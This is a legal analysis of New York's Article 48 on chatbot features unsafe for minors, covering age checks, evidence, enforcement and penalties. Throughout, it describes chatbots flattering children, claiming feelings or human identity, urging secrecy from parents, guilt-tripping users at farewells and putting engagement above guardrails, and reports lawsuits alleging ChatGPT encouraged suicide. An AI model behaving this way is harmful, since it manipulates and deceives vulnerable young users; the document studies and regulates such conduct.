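The Business Council, a lobby group, opposed an earlier version of the bill in its May memo, *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026). It said the bill imposed "two conflicting standards" because the definition of a covered minor depends on actual knowledge, yet companies must check every user's age. The council preferred California's SB 243, which gives companies duties towards children they know about but does not require them to check everyone's age. New York's own Article 47 has no general age check either.

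The two standards can work together. A company has to check age before it turns on an unsafe feature, and the knowledge standard then limits its responsibility if the check was wrong. Lawmakers seem to have wanted both, since the bill's first printed version, from January, combined them and the legislature kept both after the Business Council objected. Under the Council's alternative, a company that never asked about age would have little obligation to its youngest users.

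The memo is more persuasive about the effect on adults. The Council complained that the bill puts all users behind an age check "before they can access standard AI functionality". Since the unsafe features include personal opinions and flattery as well as sexual content, an adult who declines the check loses some ordinary chatbot behaviour. The Council also read section 1804 as requiring every company to offer age checks, whatever its chatbot does. The final wording, under which an operator "must make available more than one age assurance method", could support that reading. But the methods exist to satisfy section 1801, and a company with no unsafe features has nothing that requires an age check under that section.

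The Business Council objected that companies would have to collect sensitive data about all users, including adults, and that the privacy risks might outweigh the protection. Digital privacy and free speech groups have opposed online age checks in general. Insurance Journal reported that by September 2025 more than 20 states had passed age verification laws, many of which faced legal challenges.

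The bill's sponsors have mostly answered this question by discussing identity documents. When Senator Gonzalez introduced the bill, she promised in an announcement on the New York State Senate's site that companies could not make users share a government ID to prove their age. Bores said much the same in the Assembly, and added that the methods would come from the attorney general's ongoing rulemaking. The legislature also strengthened this part of the bill. The January version required only one method that either did not rely "solely" on government ID or kept the user anonymous, while the final version requires a choice of methods and drops "solely".

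This answers only part of the objection. A face scan is also sensitive, and many people would rather show a licence than have a company infer their age from what they write, which is roughly how OpenAI's age prediction works. The duty to delete protects privacy more than the rule about documents does, because a company cannot leak a selfie it no longer has, but users will find it hard to confirm the deletion. The surest protection is the design that EPIC recommended. Article 48 allows that design but does not require it, so a company may instead check every New Yorker at sign-up.

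## How could the state prove that a chatbot broke the rules?

For some of the twelve unsafe features, one saved conversation could be enough proof. If a chatbot tells a child that it is a real girl, or asks him to keep their talks secret, the attorney general can show a judge the words. Flattery is harder to prove because she would have to show that the praise went beyond ordinary encouragement. To prove that a company put engagement above safety, she would probably need its internal documents. As is usual in civil lawsuits, her account has to be more likely true than not.

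The state would also have to show that the user was in New York, and that the company either knew the user was a minor or had not properly checked. Those facts should usually be easier to prove than the feature itself.

### Is one stray reply a violation?

Section 1800(8) of the final print, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines unsafe features as "design features that, at any point" in an interaction, do one of the things it lists. Most of these involve generating a certain kind of output.

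Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer ninety-nine times and a bad one the hundredth. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that studies data protection, has asked whether a single unexpected output could make a company liable.

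The attorney general would argue that a single output could break the rules. "At any point" sounds absolute, and nothing in the definition requires a pattern, an intention or even knowledge of the problem. Other states' companion laws require "reasonable measures" against risks such as excessive praise, as Fox Rothschild noted. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have kept minors away from companion chatbots "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York adopted neither of these milder tests. The plural "outputs" doesn't help companies much either, because New York's General Construction Law generally treats plural words as including the singular.

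A company would reply that the law forbids providing features, not individual outputs. If one output were enough, the words "design features that" would add nothing, and courts try to give every word some effect. "Generate" may also describe a regular behaviour, as in "a machine that makes ice". On this view, "at any point" refers to timing, so a company could not defend a chatbot that declares its love in the third hour by showing that it complied for the first two.

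The company could add that the attorney general's reading would make compliance impossible. Suppose one reply in 100,000 breaks a rule, and New Yorkers whose age nobody has checked receive two million replies a day. The chatbot would then produce 20 forbidden replies a day. The company could argue that this reading effectively bans chatbots for minors, and that legislators would have written an explicit ban if they had wanted one.

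The company has the better argument about what the state must prove, but this may not help it much in practice. A single reply is still evidence of a feature, and the feature does not have to appear often. If investigators can reproduce the reply, or if the company knew about the problem and did not fix it, a judge is unlikely to accept that the reply was a fluke. Neither side could easily settle the matter by tracing one reply to its cause. Meador, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said in a September 2025 statement that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output".

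### What counts as a design feature?

Article 48 doesn't define "design feature", and people who write about chatbots use the phrase in several ways. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report by the think tank ITIF, gives loot boxes, daily login rewards and timed virtual prizes as examples. These are features that an engineer can switch on or off and a lawyer can find in the code.

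ARI, an AI policy group, uses the phrase more broadly. Its examples include first-person pronouns, jokes and imitation empathy. A developer can request these in a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. An even broader meaning would include habits a model picks up in training. A California Legislature analysis traces sycophancy to reinforcement learning that favours pleasant short-term interactions, which would mean a chatbot can flatter people without anyone telling it to.

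New York's list makes sense only with one of the broader meanings of "design", since chatbots rarely have a setting that turns flattery or personal opinions on and off. A company could still argue that an accidental result of training isn't "design". That argument is reasonable if the company had tried to remove the behaviour, but much weaker if it measured the behaviour, found that users liked it and released the model anyway.

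### How the drafts changed the burden of proof

The January draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have banned chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me". An investigator could have found violations with a word search in almost any conversation with almost any chatbot. Legislators dropped the ban in the May version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), so the state now has to prove what a chatbot's sentences mean.

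The same revision removed the reference to the user's safety from the flattery rule. Under the January wording, the state would have had to prove both the flattery and the danger, for example by showing that a chatbot praised the willpower of a girl who had stopped eating. Now it has to prove only the flattery. However, judges could have used the reference to safety to distinguish harmful flattery from good manners. Without it, the state can expect a longer argument about what counts as flattery.

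Two other changes in May helped the state more clearly. The January draft presented most of the features as ways to "simulate companionship", so a company could have argued that a compliment from a maths-tutoring chatbot didn't simulate companionship. The final text covers each feature whether or not it does. Legislators also added the words "prompted or unprompted" to the rule on personal opinions and emotional appeals, so a company can't defend an opinion by showing that the child asked for it.

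### Which features are easiest to prove?

| Features | What the state would need | What the company could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human (a), claiming a relationship (b), promoting self-harm or drug abuse (i), urging secrecy or isolation (j), sexual content (l) | Often a single transcript | Context, such as whether the words belong to a character in a story |
| Using old personal information (f) | Transcripts with times, and ideally memory records | What counts as a "personal" matter |
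| Opinions and emotional appeals (c), flattery (d), unprompted emotional content (e), deception about being a machine (g) | Usually several transcripts and a judgment about their meaning | Where normal conversation ends |
| Engagement above guardrails (k) | Internal rules, product tests and the resulting outputs | Whether engagement was the reason for the failure |
| Features added by regulation (h) | A regulation, which does not exist yet | Nothing so far |

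Of the rules in the list, the limit on personal information comes closest to being measurable. An investigator could tell a chatbot on Monday evening that he had broken his wrist, then ask for an exercise plan on Tuesday night. If the chatbot leaves out push-ups and mentions the broken wrist as the reason, its reply shows that it used health information from more than twelve hours earlier. If it leaves them out without explanation, the investigator would have to compare the plan with one from a fresh account, or get the company's records of what the system retrieved. The twelve-hour limit applies even within one long session, so Brinsa's point that the law doesn't define a "session" matters less here.

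But the easiest violations to prove are not always the most harmful. In an FPF example that Brinsa relays, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. Article 48 may forbid the chatbot to warn her based on what she said the day before. If it did warn her, the attorney general could prove the violation from the timestamps of the two messages, but it would be foolish to bring a case over a warning that protected a child.

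Violations of paragraph (k), which concerns engagement, would be the hardest to prove. The Business Council called the paragraph "vague and circular", since a helpful answer also keeps people using a product. The state would have to identify a guardrail, find an output that broke it and connect the failure to the pursuit of engagement. For example, a company might have a rule that its chatbot must end romantic role-play with teenagers. If the company learned that the rule shortened conversations and then let the chatbot ignore it, the emails about that decision would be better evidence than any transcript.

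### Test accounts, chat logs and documents

Investigators can gather a lot of evidence without the company's help, and they don't have to pose as children. If a chatbot tells an adult investigator in Albany that it misses him, and the company hasn't checked his age, the company has probably broken the law.

An adult investigator can usefully pose as a 14-year-old, because the company might otherwise claim that it had inferred from his behaviour that he was an adult, which could be a permitted method of age assurance. But the company can't have "actual knowledge" that a 40-year-old is a minor, so the state's case would rest on the company's failure to check his age. If he passes a proper age check, the company can lawfully offer him the unsafe features, and the test can't prove a violation.

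If a chatbot breaks a rule in 1% of conversations, investigators need to run about 300 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If the rate is one in 10,000, they need about 30,000, which is feasible only with software. A chatbot could therefore pass 300 of its company's own tests and still break the rule with thousands of children. Investigators should also record each test's date, settings and model version, since companies often change a chatbot without changing its name.

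A company's terms of service may forbid automated testing. Section 1802(3) voids contract terms that "burden the enforcement" of liability under Article 48, so such a clause probably wouldn't protect the company.

Chat logs show what the chatbot sent to real children, which helps the state answer the objection that an investigator provoked the chatbot. That objection matters most under paragraph (e), because that rule allows direct responses to the user. The logs may well still exist, since Article 48 requires companies to delete the data they collect for age checks but not conversations, and families may have copies on a phone.

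The best evidence of a chatbot's design is in the company's internal documents, such as model specifications, the hidden instructions it gives the chatbot, training records and the results of product experiments. Public statements can also help. FPF's *Concepts in AI Governance Personality vs. Personalization* (2025) quotes a 2023 announcement in which Meta described creating AIs with "more personality, opinions, and interests". A lawyer could use such a statement to show that a company gave its chatbots opinions on purpose, but it proves nothing about what the product does for New York teenagers today. A written policy against flattery is similarly weak evidence for the defence because, as Brinsa argues, it reveals little about what the chatbot told a particular child.

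### Could a sycophancy score prove a violation?

Researchers have measured some of the behaviour on New York's list. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an audit of how six popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. Across 1,200 real farewells, 43% of the responses used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. A guilt appeal also fits the ban on emotional appeals in paragraph (c). The sponsor's memo on the bill describes a similar practice, in which chatbots simulate sadness when young users abandon them.

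The audit alone would not be enough to win a case, because its 43% figure combines six apps and the attorney general would normally have to prove what one company's product did. The state could repeat the audit on one product, from inside New York, after the law takes effect. With 200 farewells, the average per app in the audit, a rate of 43% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is precise enough for a court.

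Safety tests by advocacy groups are weaker evidence of how common a behaviour is, and cannot establish it by themselves. They can show that a product is capable of the behaviour, which might be enough if one reply is a violation. Torney (2025), who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companions failed basic safety tests, claimed to have feelings and presented themselves as trusted friends. A defence lawyer would bring up Common Sense Media's part in developing the bill.

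Surveys are even further from proving a violation. According to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), Common Sense Media's 2025 survey sampled 1,060 teenagers. About a third found talking to AI companions as satisfying as talking to real-life friends, and a third had felt uncomfortable with something a chatbot did. Those answers are a reason to investigate, but they don't identify any forbidden output.

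The most useful test for flattery would change only one thing at a time. Suppose investigators send a chatbot the same weak essay 400 times. In half the messages a student claims to have written it, and in the other half the student says a classmate did. If the chatbot praises the essay 80% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second, the difference cannot come from the essay. The chatbot is telling students what they want to hear about their own work, which is close to the ordinary meaning of sycophancy.

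A published benchmark score would be less persuasive. AI researchers often use "sycophancy" for something narrower, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They may also test the model without the instructions a company adds in its app. Unlike the state's rules on age checks, Article 48 sets no numerical limit, so a score of 12% wouldn't establish whether a chatbot broke the rules. A court would probably allow an expert to present a well-designed score as evidence of a tendency, but also expect to see actual conversations.

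### Is the wording too vague?

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at FPF, thinks several categories are too loosely defined. She told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", and ABC News reports her view that this could complicate enforcement. FPF's example is a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The sentence could be flattery or the kindest response to a painful confession. It also suggests that the chatbot feels pride, so the state would probably do better to rely on paragraph (a).

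The industry group CCIA (2026) made a related objection in June, that businesses could not tell in advance whether their products complied. Its letter still quoted the January wording on flattery, but the objection is stronger now that the reference to safety is gone. The Business Council warned that the bill would cover useful tools, but some of its examples are poor. "How can I help you today?" isn't an emotional question in any normal sense. The Council was right, though, that a mental health tool could not open by asking a child, "How are you feeling?"

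Supporters have good reason to want broad language, since each reply may look harmless on its own. Common Sense Media blames "emotional mirroring, persistent validation, and constant availability" for children's attachment to chatbots in *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet for legislators. It adds that children who start with schoolwork and then move on to personal subjects are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. In the ABA Journal's *State Regulation*, Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, describes flattery and constant agreement as part of the same manipulation. A law that banned only specific phrases would also be easy to evade, because a chatbot barred from saying "I love you" could say "You're the best part of my day" instead.

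This argument is a better reason to ban a pattern of behaviour than to punish one compliment. If the harm comes from months of validation, it is fair to expect the state to prove more than a single warm reply. Citizen Portal's summary of the Assembly debate also supports this view, describing sycophancy as "repeated, uncritical reinforcement". If those were the sponsor's words, companies will quote them in court. But AI software wrote the summary, and the enacted text doesn't contain the word "repeated".

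The attorney general could settle much of this herself. Section 1803 lets her write rules needed to carry out and enforce the law, so she could define flattery as praise that has little to do with the quality of the work, or publish the tests her office will use. She could not cancel a ban that the legislature enacted, either through these rules or through her power to add features under paragraph (h). She also doesn't have to clarify the law. Until she does, companies have to guess what it requires, and the cautious ones will probably make their chatbots colder than necessary.

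### A poem from a 14-year-old

Suppose a girl in Syracuse tells a chatbot that she is 14 and shares a poem about her late grandfather's boat. The company has not checked her age. The chatbot replies, "What a beautiful poem! You have a real gift. You must miss him very much."

The last sentence is probably lawful. It comments on her feelings, but it responds directly to a poem about loss, as paragraph (e) allows. The state could argue that the first sentence expresses the chatbot's own opinion. The state's case would be stronger if the chatbot had written "I love it", because paragraph (c) covers outputs "framed as" personal opinions.

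"You have a real gift" is the most likely example of flattery, but the transcript alone can't settle whether it is, because the girl may well have a gift. Investigators could send the chatbot her poem, a clumsy poem and a shopping list broken into short lines, 50 times each from new accounts. If it says the writer has a real gift 46, 45 and 41 times, respectively, its praise has almost nothing to do with the writing, and the state has a good case. If the numbers are 30, 6 and 0, the company can say that its chatbot encourages children who write well, as a teacher would. An internal instruction to open every reply with a compliment would help the state in either case.

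The state would not need this testing if the conversation had been slightly different. If the chatbot had added that the poem made it cry, the state could rely on paragraph (a) and the transcript. If it had asked her the following evening how she was coping without her grandfather, the timestamps would support a case under paragraph (f). A sensible lawyer would start with those messages and might leave out the flattery.

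## What happens when someone complains to the attorney general?

A complaint can lead Attorney General James's office to investigate a chatbot company, but the office doesn't have to investigate, sue or reply. Section 1802 of the New York State Senate's final print requires her to maintain a website for "complaints, information or referrals from members of the public". It also lets her go to court "upon complaint or otherwise", so she could act on a news story or her staff's tests.

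Nearly anyone can complain through the website, including a parent, a teacher or the child. Section 1802 doesn't require the person to live in New York or to have suffered any harm. But it sets no deadline for a reply and gives the person who complains no right to compensation. If the attorney general sues and wins, a court can order damages, but the section doesn't specify who receives them. A complainant can't force the attorney general to sue, because under the section she "may" bring a case, and New York courts very rarely order officials to use a power that the legislature left to their judgment.

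### Where to complain before the law takes effect

The attorney general's office must run the website once Article 48 takes effect, which is on 1 January 2027 under current law or in June if the legislature passes the expected delay. The office could open the site early, but it is unconfirmed whether it has. In the meantime, people can use its general complaint service. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* reported in November that New Yorkers can send consumer complaints and information about suspected violations through the office.

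James can already act on some chatbot complaints under older laws. If a companion app has no procedure for responding to messages about suicide, its operator has broken Article 47. If a company falsely advertises its chatbot as safe for children, it may have broken section 349 of the General Business Law, which bans deceptive business practices. New York recently widened that section through the FAIR Business Practices Act. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the attorney general can now also sue over unfair or abusive conduct, while private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception. Abusive conduct can include exploiting a person's reasonable reliance on someone else to act in their interest. A chatbot that wins a child's trust and then exploits it might qualify, though the company would argue that nobody can reasonably rely on software in that way.

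A good complaint gives the exact words and time of each message, the product's name, where the child was, and whether the company ever checked the child's age. Parents should also write to the company, because a complaint to the state doesn't by itself give the company "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. A message to the company probably does, and the company could then no longer rely on an earlier age check for protection.

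### From complaint to lawsuit

Article 48 covers the first and last steps of a case. For the steps in between, the attorney general's office relies mostly on New York's Executive Law, which gives it general powers over businesses.

| Step | What the office can do | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Take complaints, information and referrals | General Business Law, section 1802(2) |
| Preliminary inquiry | Compare complaints, test the chatbot, ask the company questions | No special power needed |
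| Subpoena | Demand documents and sworn testimony | Executive Law, section 63(12); General Business Law, section 349(f), for deceptive, unfair or abusive conduct |
| Negotiation | Discuss changes and payments | No statute requires it |
| Settlement | Accept an "assurance of discontinuance" | Executive Law, section 63(15) |
| Lawsuit | Ask a court for orders and money | General Business Law, section 1802(1) |

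Suppose the law is in force and a mother in Rochester reports that a companion app told her 13-year-old son to keep their chats secret from her. In ordinary consumer disputes, such as those over refunds, the attorney general's office often forwards the complaint to the business and asks for an answer. Forwarding this complaint would warn the company before investigators had recorded how its chatbot behaves. They would do better to open test accounts first, save the replies and look for similar complaints. The mother's screenshots could be enough to justify a full investigation, because urging secrecy is one of the easier violations to prove. A complaint about flattery would probably matter only if many others reported the same thing.

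The next step is a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Section 1802 doesn't mention subpoenas, so the office would use section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent illegality in business. A chatbot case can easily meet that test, since "repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person. The office could then demand the company's internal documents.

The company could ask a judge to cancel the subpoena. Judges usually uphold a subpoena if the office has authority over the subject, has some factual basis for its inquiry and asks for relevant material. The screenshots would supply the factual basis. Large companies more often negotiate over how much they must hand over, which can take months.

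Article 48 does not entitle a company to a warning before a lawsuit or a grace period to fix the problem. If the attorney general's office also wanted a court order under section 349, it would normally have to give the company five business days to explain in writing why the office should not sue. Most companies would hear from the office long before that, because a settlement saves both sides a lot of work.

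In New York such a settlement is often an assurance of discontinuance, a written promise to stop the unlawful practice that the attorney general accepts instead of suing. The company typically also pays money and may have to report to the office for several years. No judge has to approve the deal. If the company later breaks its promise, evidence of the breach is prima facie proof that it broke the law, so it will lose the next case unless it can rebut that evidence. A settlement might change the app for every child in the state, while the Rochester family receives nothing and learns of the deal from a press release.

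If the talks fail, James can sue in New York's Supreme Court, the state's main trial court. Section 1802 lets her choose between two procedures. An ordinary action allows both sides to collect evidence and may end in a trial. A special proceeding is faster, because the judge can decide on the written evidence if the parties don't seriously dispute the facts. It would suit a case built on a few clear transcripts, while a case about flattery or engagement would probably need an ordinary action.

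James can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, or sue a company that is "about to" break the law. For example, she could try to stop a company from launching a romantic chatbot that it had advertised to 15-year-olds. For past violations, New York's general time limits would probably give her three years to seek penalties under Article 48 and six years to bring a claim under section 63(12).

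### The ASSET unit

James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, on 17 November 2026. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads it. In *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026), James wrote that the unit is part of that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, an existing team in the office.

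ASSET may not lead chatbot cases. StateScoop reported that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, the law on advanced AI models, but will "help enforce" several other laws, including Articles 47 and 48. The Bureau of Internet and Technology could therefore run a case about a companion app while ASSET's specialists analyse the model. ASSET also works on data security, deceptive business practices, intimate images made with AI, and advertisements that use AI in place of human performers.

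EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) said that the unit was still hiring in November. None of the reports on the announcement gives a budget or a number of staff. If Article 48 takes effect on 1 January, the unit will be about six weeks old when the first complaints arrive, and it will also have to start enforcing the RAISE Act on 1 January.

The RAISE Act gives the state a regular supply of information. According to EconoTimes, the largest developers must register with an office in the Department of Financial Services, and covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Article 48 doesn't create a register of chatbots or require companies to report violations, so a company that discovers its chatbot has been telling children to keep secrets can fix the problem without telling anyone. The attorney general therefore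 depends much more on complaints, her own tests and people inside the companies.

James will still be attorney general when the law takes effect. She won re-election in November, according to WAMC's *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term* (2026), and her new four-year term begins on 1 January 2027. Because her office helped develop the bill, she has more reason than most attorneys general would to make it work.

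### Reports from people inside AI companies

In September 2026 James asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices, which they can do anonymously through a whistleblower portal on her office's website. The appeal applied to anyone with relevant inside knowledge and named no company or investigation (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). It mentioned the RAISE Act, New York's data security law and federal laws such as the one against computer hacking.

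Hochul signed Article 48 about six weeks after the appeal, but a worker could still use the same portal to report a chatbot that is unsafe for minors. These reports could matter most for paragraph (k), the rule on engagement and guardrails, because the state would probably need internal documents that parents cannot see.

If investigators can't ask an anonymous complainant follow-up questions, they may not be able to tell a serious report from an office rumour. An anonymous message is also poor evidence in court, though it can still help investigators decide which documents to demand. Workers in New York who give their names have some protection under section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which forbids employers to retaliate against people who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. Many of the people who build these chatbots work in California and would have to rely mainly on that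 state's protections.

### Adding unsafe features by regulation

James can also respond to complaints by writing rules under section 1803. If parents keep reporting a design the legislature didn't foresee, she could use paragraph (h) to add it to the list of unsafe features without a new law.

Under paragraph (h), the attorney general can ban additional design features only if they simulate companionship or a personal relationship, or are deceptive to minors. A "friendship meter" that rises each day a child talks to the chatbot and a false typing delay that makes children think a person is writing would both be good candidates. She could not use the paragraph to ban a chatbot from encouraging violence, which the legislature left out of the final list, unless the feature also simulated a relationship or was deceptive to children. If a rule went further than the paragraph allows, a company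 could ask a court to strike it down.

The ordinary procedure for a new rule is slow:

1. The office publishes a proposal in the State Register, New York's official journal of rules.
2. The public has at least 60 days to comment.
3. If the office makes substantial changes, it publishes a revised proposal and takes comments for another 45 days.
4. The office publishes the final rule, which may set a later start date.

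An emergency rule can take effect immediately, but the office has to explain why public health, safety or welfare requires it. The rule expires after 90 days unless the office renews it. James could more easily defend an emergency ban after a child's death than one aimed at friendship meters.

The record of the attorney general's office suggests that a new rule would take longer than the ordinary minimum. The SAFE for Kids Act became law in June 2024, and the office's rules on age checks start about two and a half years later. A ban on one feature is much simpler and should take less time, but a company would still have months of notice before it had to comply.

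Section 1803 could also help complainants. James could promise to acknowledge complaints within a set number of days, or publish the number of complaints about each product, though Article 48 doesn't require either.

### How quickly is the office likely to act?

Article 47 provides little evidence. When it took effect in November 2025, Hochul reminded companies of their duties in an open letter, and James said they must ensure their products "do not manipulate or harm" users, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Reports on ASSET a year later list Article 47 among the laws the office can use, but they don't mention a case under it. There may still have been one, because the office can investigate for a long time without announcing it, and a small settlement may attract little attention. But if the office had won a major case under Article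 47, James would probably have mentioned it when she announced the unit.

The cases against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, give a better idea of how long a dispute with a large company can last. New York and other states announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021 and sued in October 2023. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims from nearly every state, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The company also agreed to stronger safety measures for children. The process took almost five years, long enough for some children who were 13 at the start to become adults.

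Cases against small companies tend to be simpler, because a small company can't easily afford years of litigation and its product may have only one or two features in dispute. In August 2025 Saturn Technologies, which makes a calendar app for high school students, agreed to pay New York $650,000 after James's office found it had failed to properly check who was using the app.

The first result under Article 48 will therefore probably be a settlement with a small companion app, perhaps within a year or so of the start date. A contested case against OpenAI or Google could last several years. It should still be somewhat easier than the Meta litigation, because Article 48 lists the forbidden features, while the states suing Meta had to apply general consumer laws to social media. A temporary court order could require a company to change its chatbot long before a final judgment.

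### Suits by other governments against OpenAI

Other states have acted without a law like New York's. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each filing a separate suit in a court of its own state. The states coordinated. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they share the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical.

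The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it knew of serious dangers. They allege that the chatbot has encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They rely on consumer protection laws and also argue that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*). Some suits add claims about the collection of children's data, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

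Several allegations closely match New York's list of unsafe features. The states say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which resembles the flattery and claims to human emotion that New York bans. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, much as paragraph (j) describes. But these states must prove that the company's conduct was deceptive or a public nuisance. New York would not have to prove either under Article 48, though it could not apply the law to anything ChatGPT did before the law took effect.

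The states want civil penalties, damages, the deletion of data, and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI shows that the models are aligned with human values. That demand has little to do with children's conversations, and it could make the cases harder to settle.

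OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The suits were seven weeks old in early December, so a judgment is probably a long way off.

New York is not part of the eight-state action, and reports on these suits don't mention a separate New York case against OpenAI. Party alone doesn't seem to explain this. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. But Arizona's is a Democrat, as James is, and so is California's, who sued OpenAI in November over what he called deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new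 lawsuit* (2026). James may be investigating privately, waiting for Article 48 or giving priority to other companies.

The earlier suits also show how much work a case of this size involves. Before Iowa sued, its chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, recommended hiring a private law firm for the investigation and any lawsuit. The firm's fee would depend on the outcome. Florida, which in June became the first state to sue OpenAI, also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida accuses them of ignoring repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state is seeking damages, penalties, restitution and the company's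 gains.

New York could benefit from these cases without joining them. If they go ahead, OpenAI will have to give the other states internal documents about how it designed and tested ChatGPT. Some may become public in court filings, and James could subpoena others once she knows they exist. Her investigators could use a 2025 memo about keeping teenagers in conversation, for example, to decide what to examine, though it would not prove a violation in 2027.

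## What penalties and damages can the attorney general win?

If Attorney General James wins a case under Article 48, a judge can order the company to change its chatbot, refund customers, give up its profits, pay for the harm it caused, and pay a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The judge can also order the company to destroy data and the algorithms it trained on that data. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty for the same conduct could be $25,000 if the court counts one violation or $250 million if it counts 10,000.

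### The remedies in section 1802

Suppose an app charges $15 a month for a character that tells children in New York it loves them. Under section 1802(1) of the New York State Senate's final print, James could ask for:

- an *injunction*, which is an order to stop or change something. The app might have to switch the character off for everyone whose age it hasn't checked.
- *preliminary relief*, which is a temporary order during the case. The character might go offline within weeks.
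- *restitution*, which returns what the company took. A father who paid for six months would get $90 back.
- *disgorgement*, which takes away the company's gains, whoever the money came from. The app might have to hand over what advertisers paid to reach those children.
- *damages*, which compensate for losses. If the character encouraged a girl to starve herself, they could cover her hospital bills.
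- a *civil penalty*, which punishes the company even if nobody lost any money.

James can ask for several of these at once, along with any other relief the court thinks proper. In older consumer cases, judges have required a performance bond, a financial guarantee that the state can draw on if the company misbehaves again. In *People v Hudson Riv. Rafting Co., Inc*, Giardino (2013) barred a rafting company from running guided trips until it posted a $50,000 bond. The same condition would suit a small companion app with few assets.

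ABC News reported that the penalties could include shutting a chatbot down. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A New York judge would have less reason to order such a ban, because Article 48 lets minors use chatbots that lack the unsafe features. An app that offers only romantic companionship might still have to close.

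Restitution may be smaller than parents expect. In *Matter of People v Applied Card Sys., Inc* (Peters, 2007), an appeal court upheld refunds of fees on credit cards whose real limits were far below the advertised ones, but refused refunds to other customers because the state hadn't tied their losses to the deception. In a 2009 decision published by New York Courts, a judge would not make Nationwide Asset Services, a debt settlement company, refund everyone because nobody had shown what share of its revenue came from unlawful conduct. A chatbot company would argue that most of the $15 a month paid for lawful conversation. The state might not have to examine every account, though. In FindLaw's *People v. Orbital Publishing Group, Inc*, a 2021 case about magazine subscriptions, an appeal court accepted a restitution figure based partly on extrapolation.

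Children who use a free chatbot have no payments to be refunded. Damages are more useful to them, and section 1802 allows damages for losses "caused directly or indirectly" by a violation. "Indirectly" could cover the wages a mother lost while caring for her sick son, or perhaps a school's extra counselling costs. James would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the illness, which is much harder than proving what it wrote. The SAFE for Kids Act uses the same phrase, but its age-check rules don't start until January 2027, so there is no body of decisions under it yet.

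### What counts as one violation?

Suppose one forbidden feature reaches 1,000 minors over 90 days, and each of them has ten conversations that contain forbidden output.

| One violation is | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature | 1 | $25,000 |
| Each day | 90 | $2.25 million |
| Each child | 1,000 | $25 million |
| Each conversation | 10,000 | $250 million |

Other New York laws specify how to count violations. Section 882 of the General Business Law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Violations and penalties*, makes each unlawful item a violation and each further day a separate one, but Article 48 has no such clause.

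The wording of section 1801 favours counting one violation per child, because it forbids an operator to provide unsafe features "to a covered user". The definition of unsafe features also covers "one or more" of them, which suggests that giving a child a chatbot with three bad features is one violation, not three. James could argue for counting each conversation, because a feature is unsafe if it misbehaves "at any point" in an interaction, and the company provides the chatbot afresh each time. The company would answer that it made one design decision and should pay for one violation. That argument is weak because it would make the penalty the same for one child as for a million.

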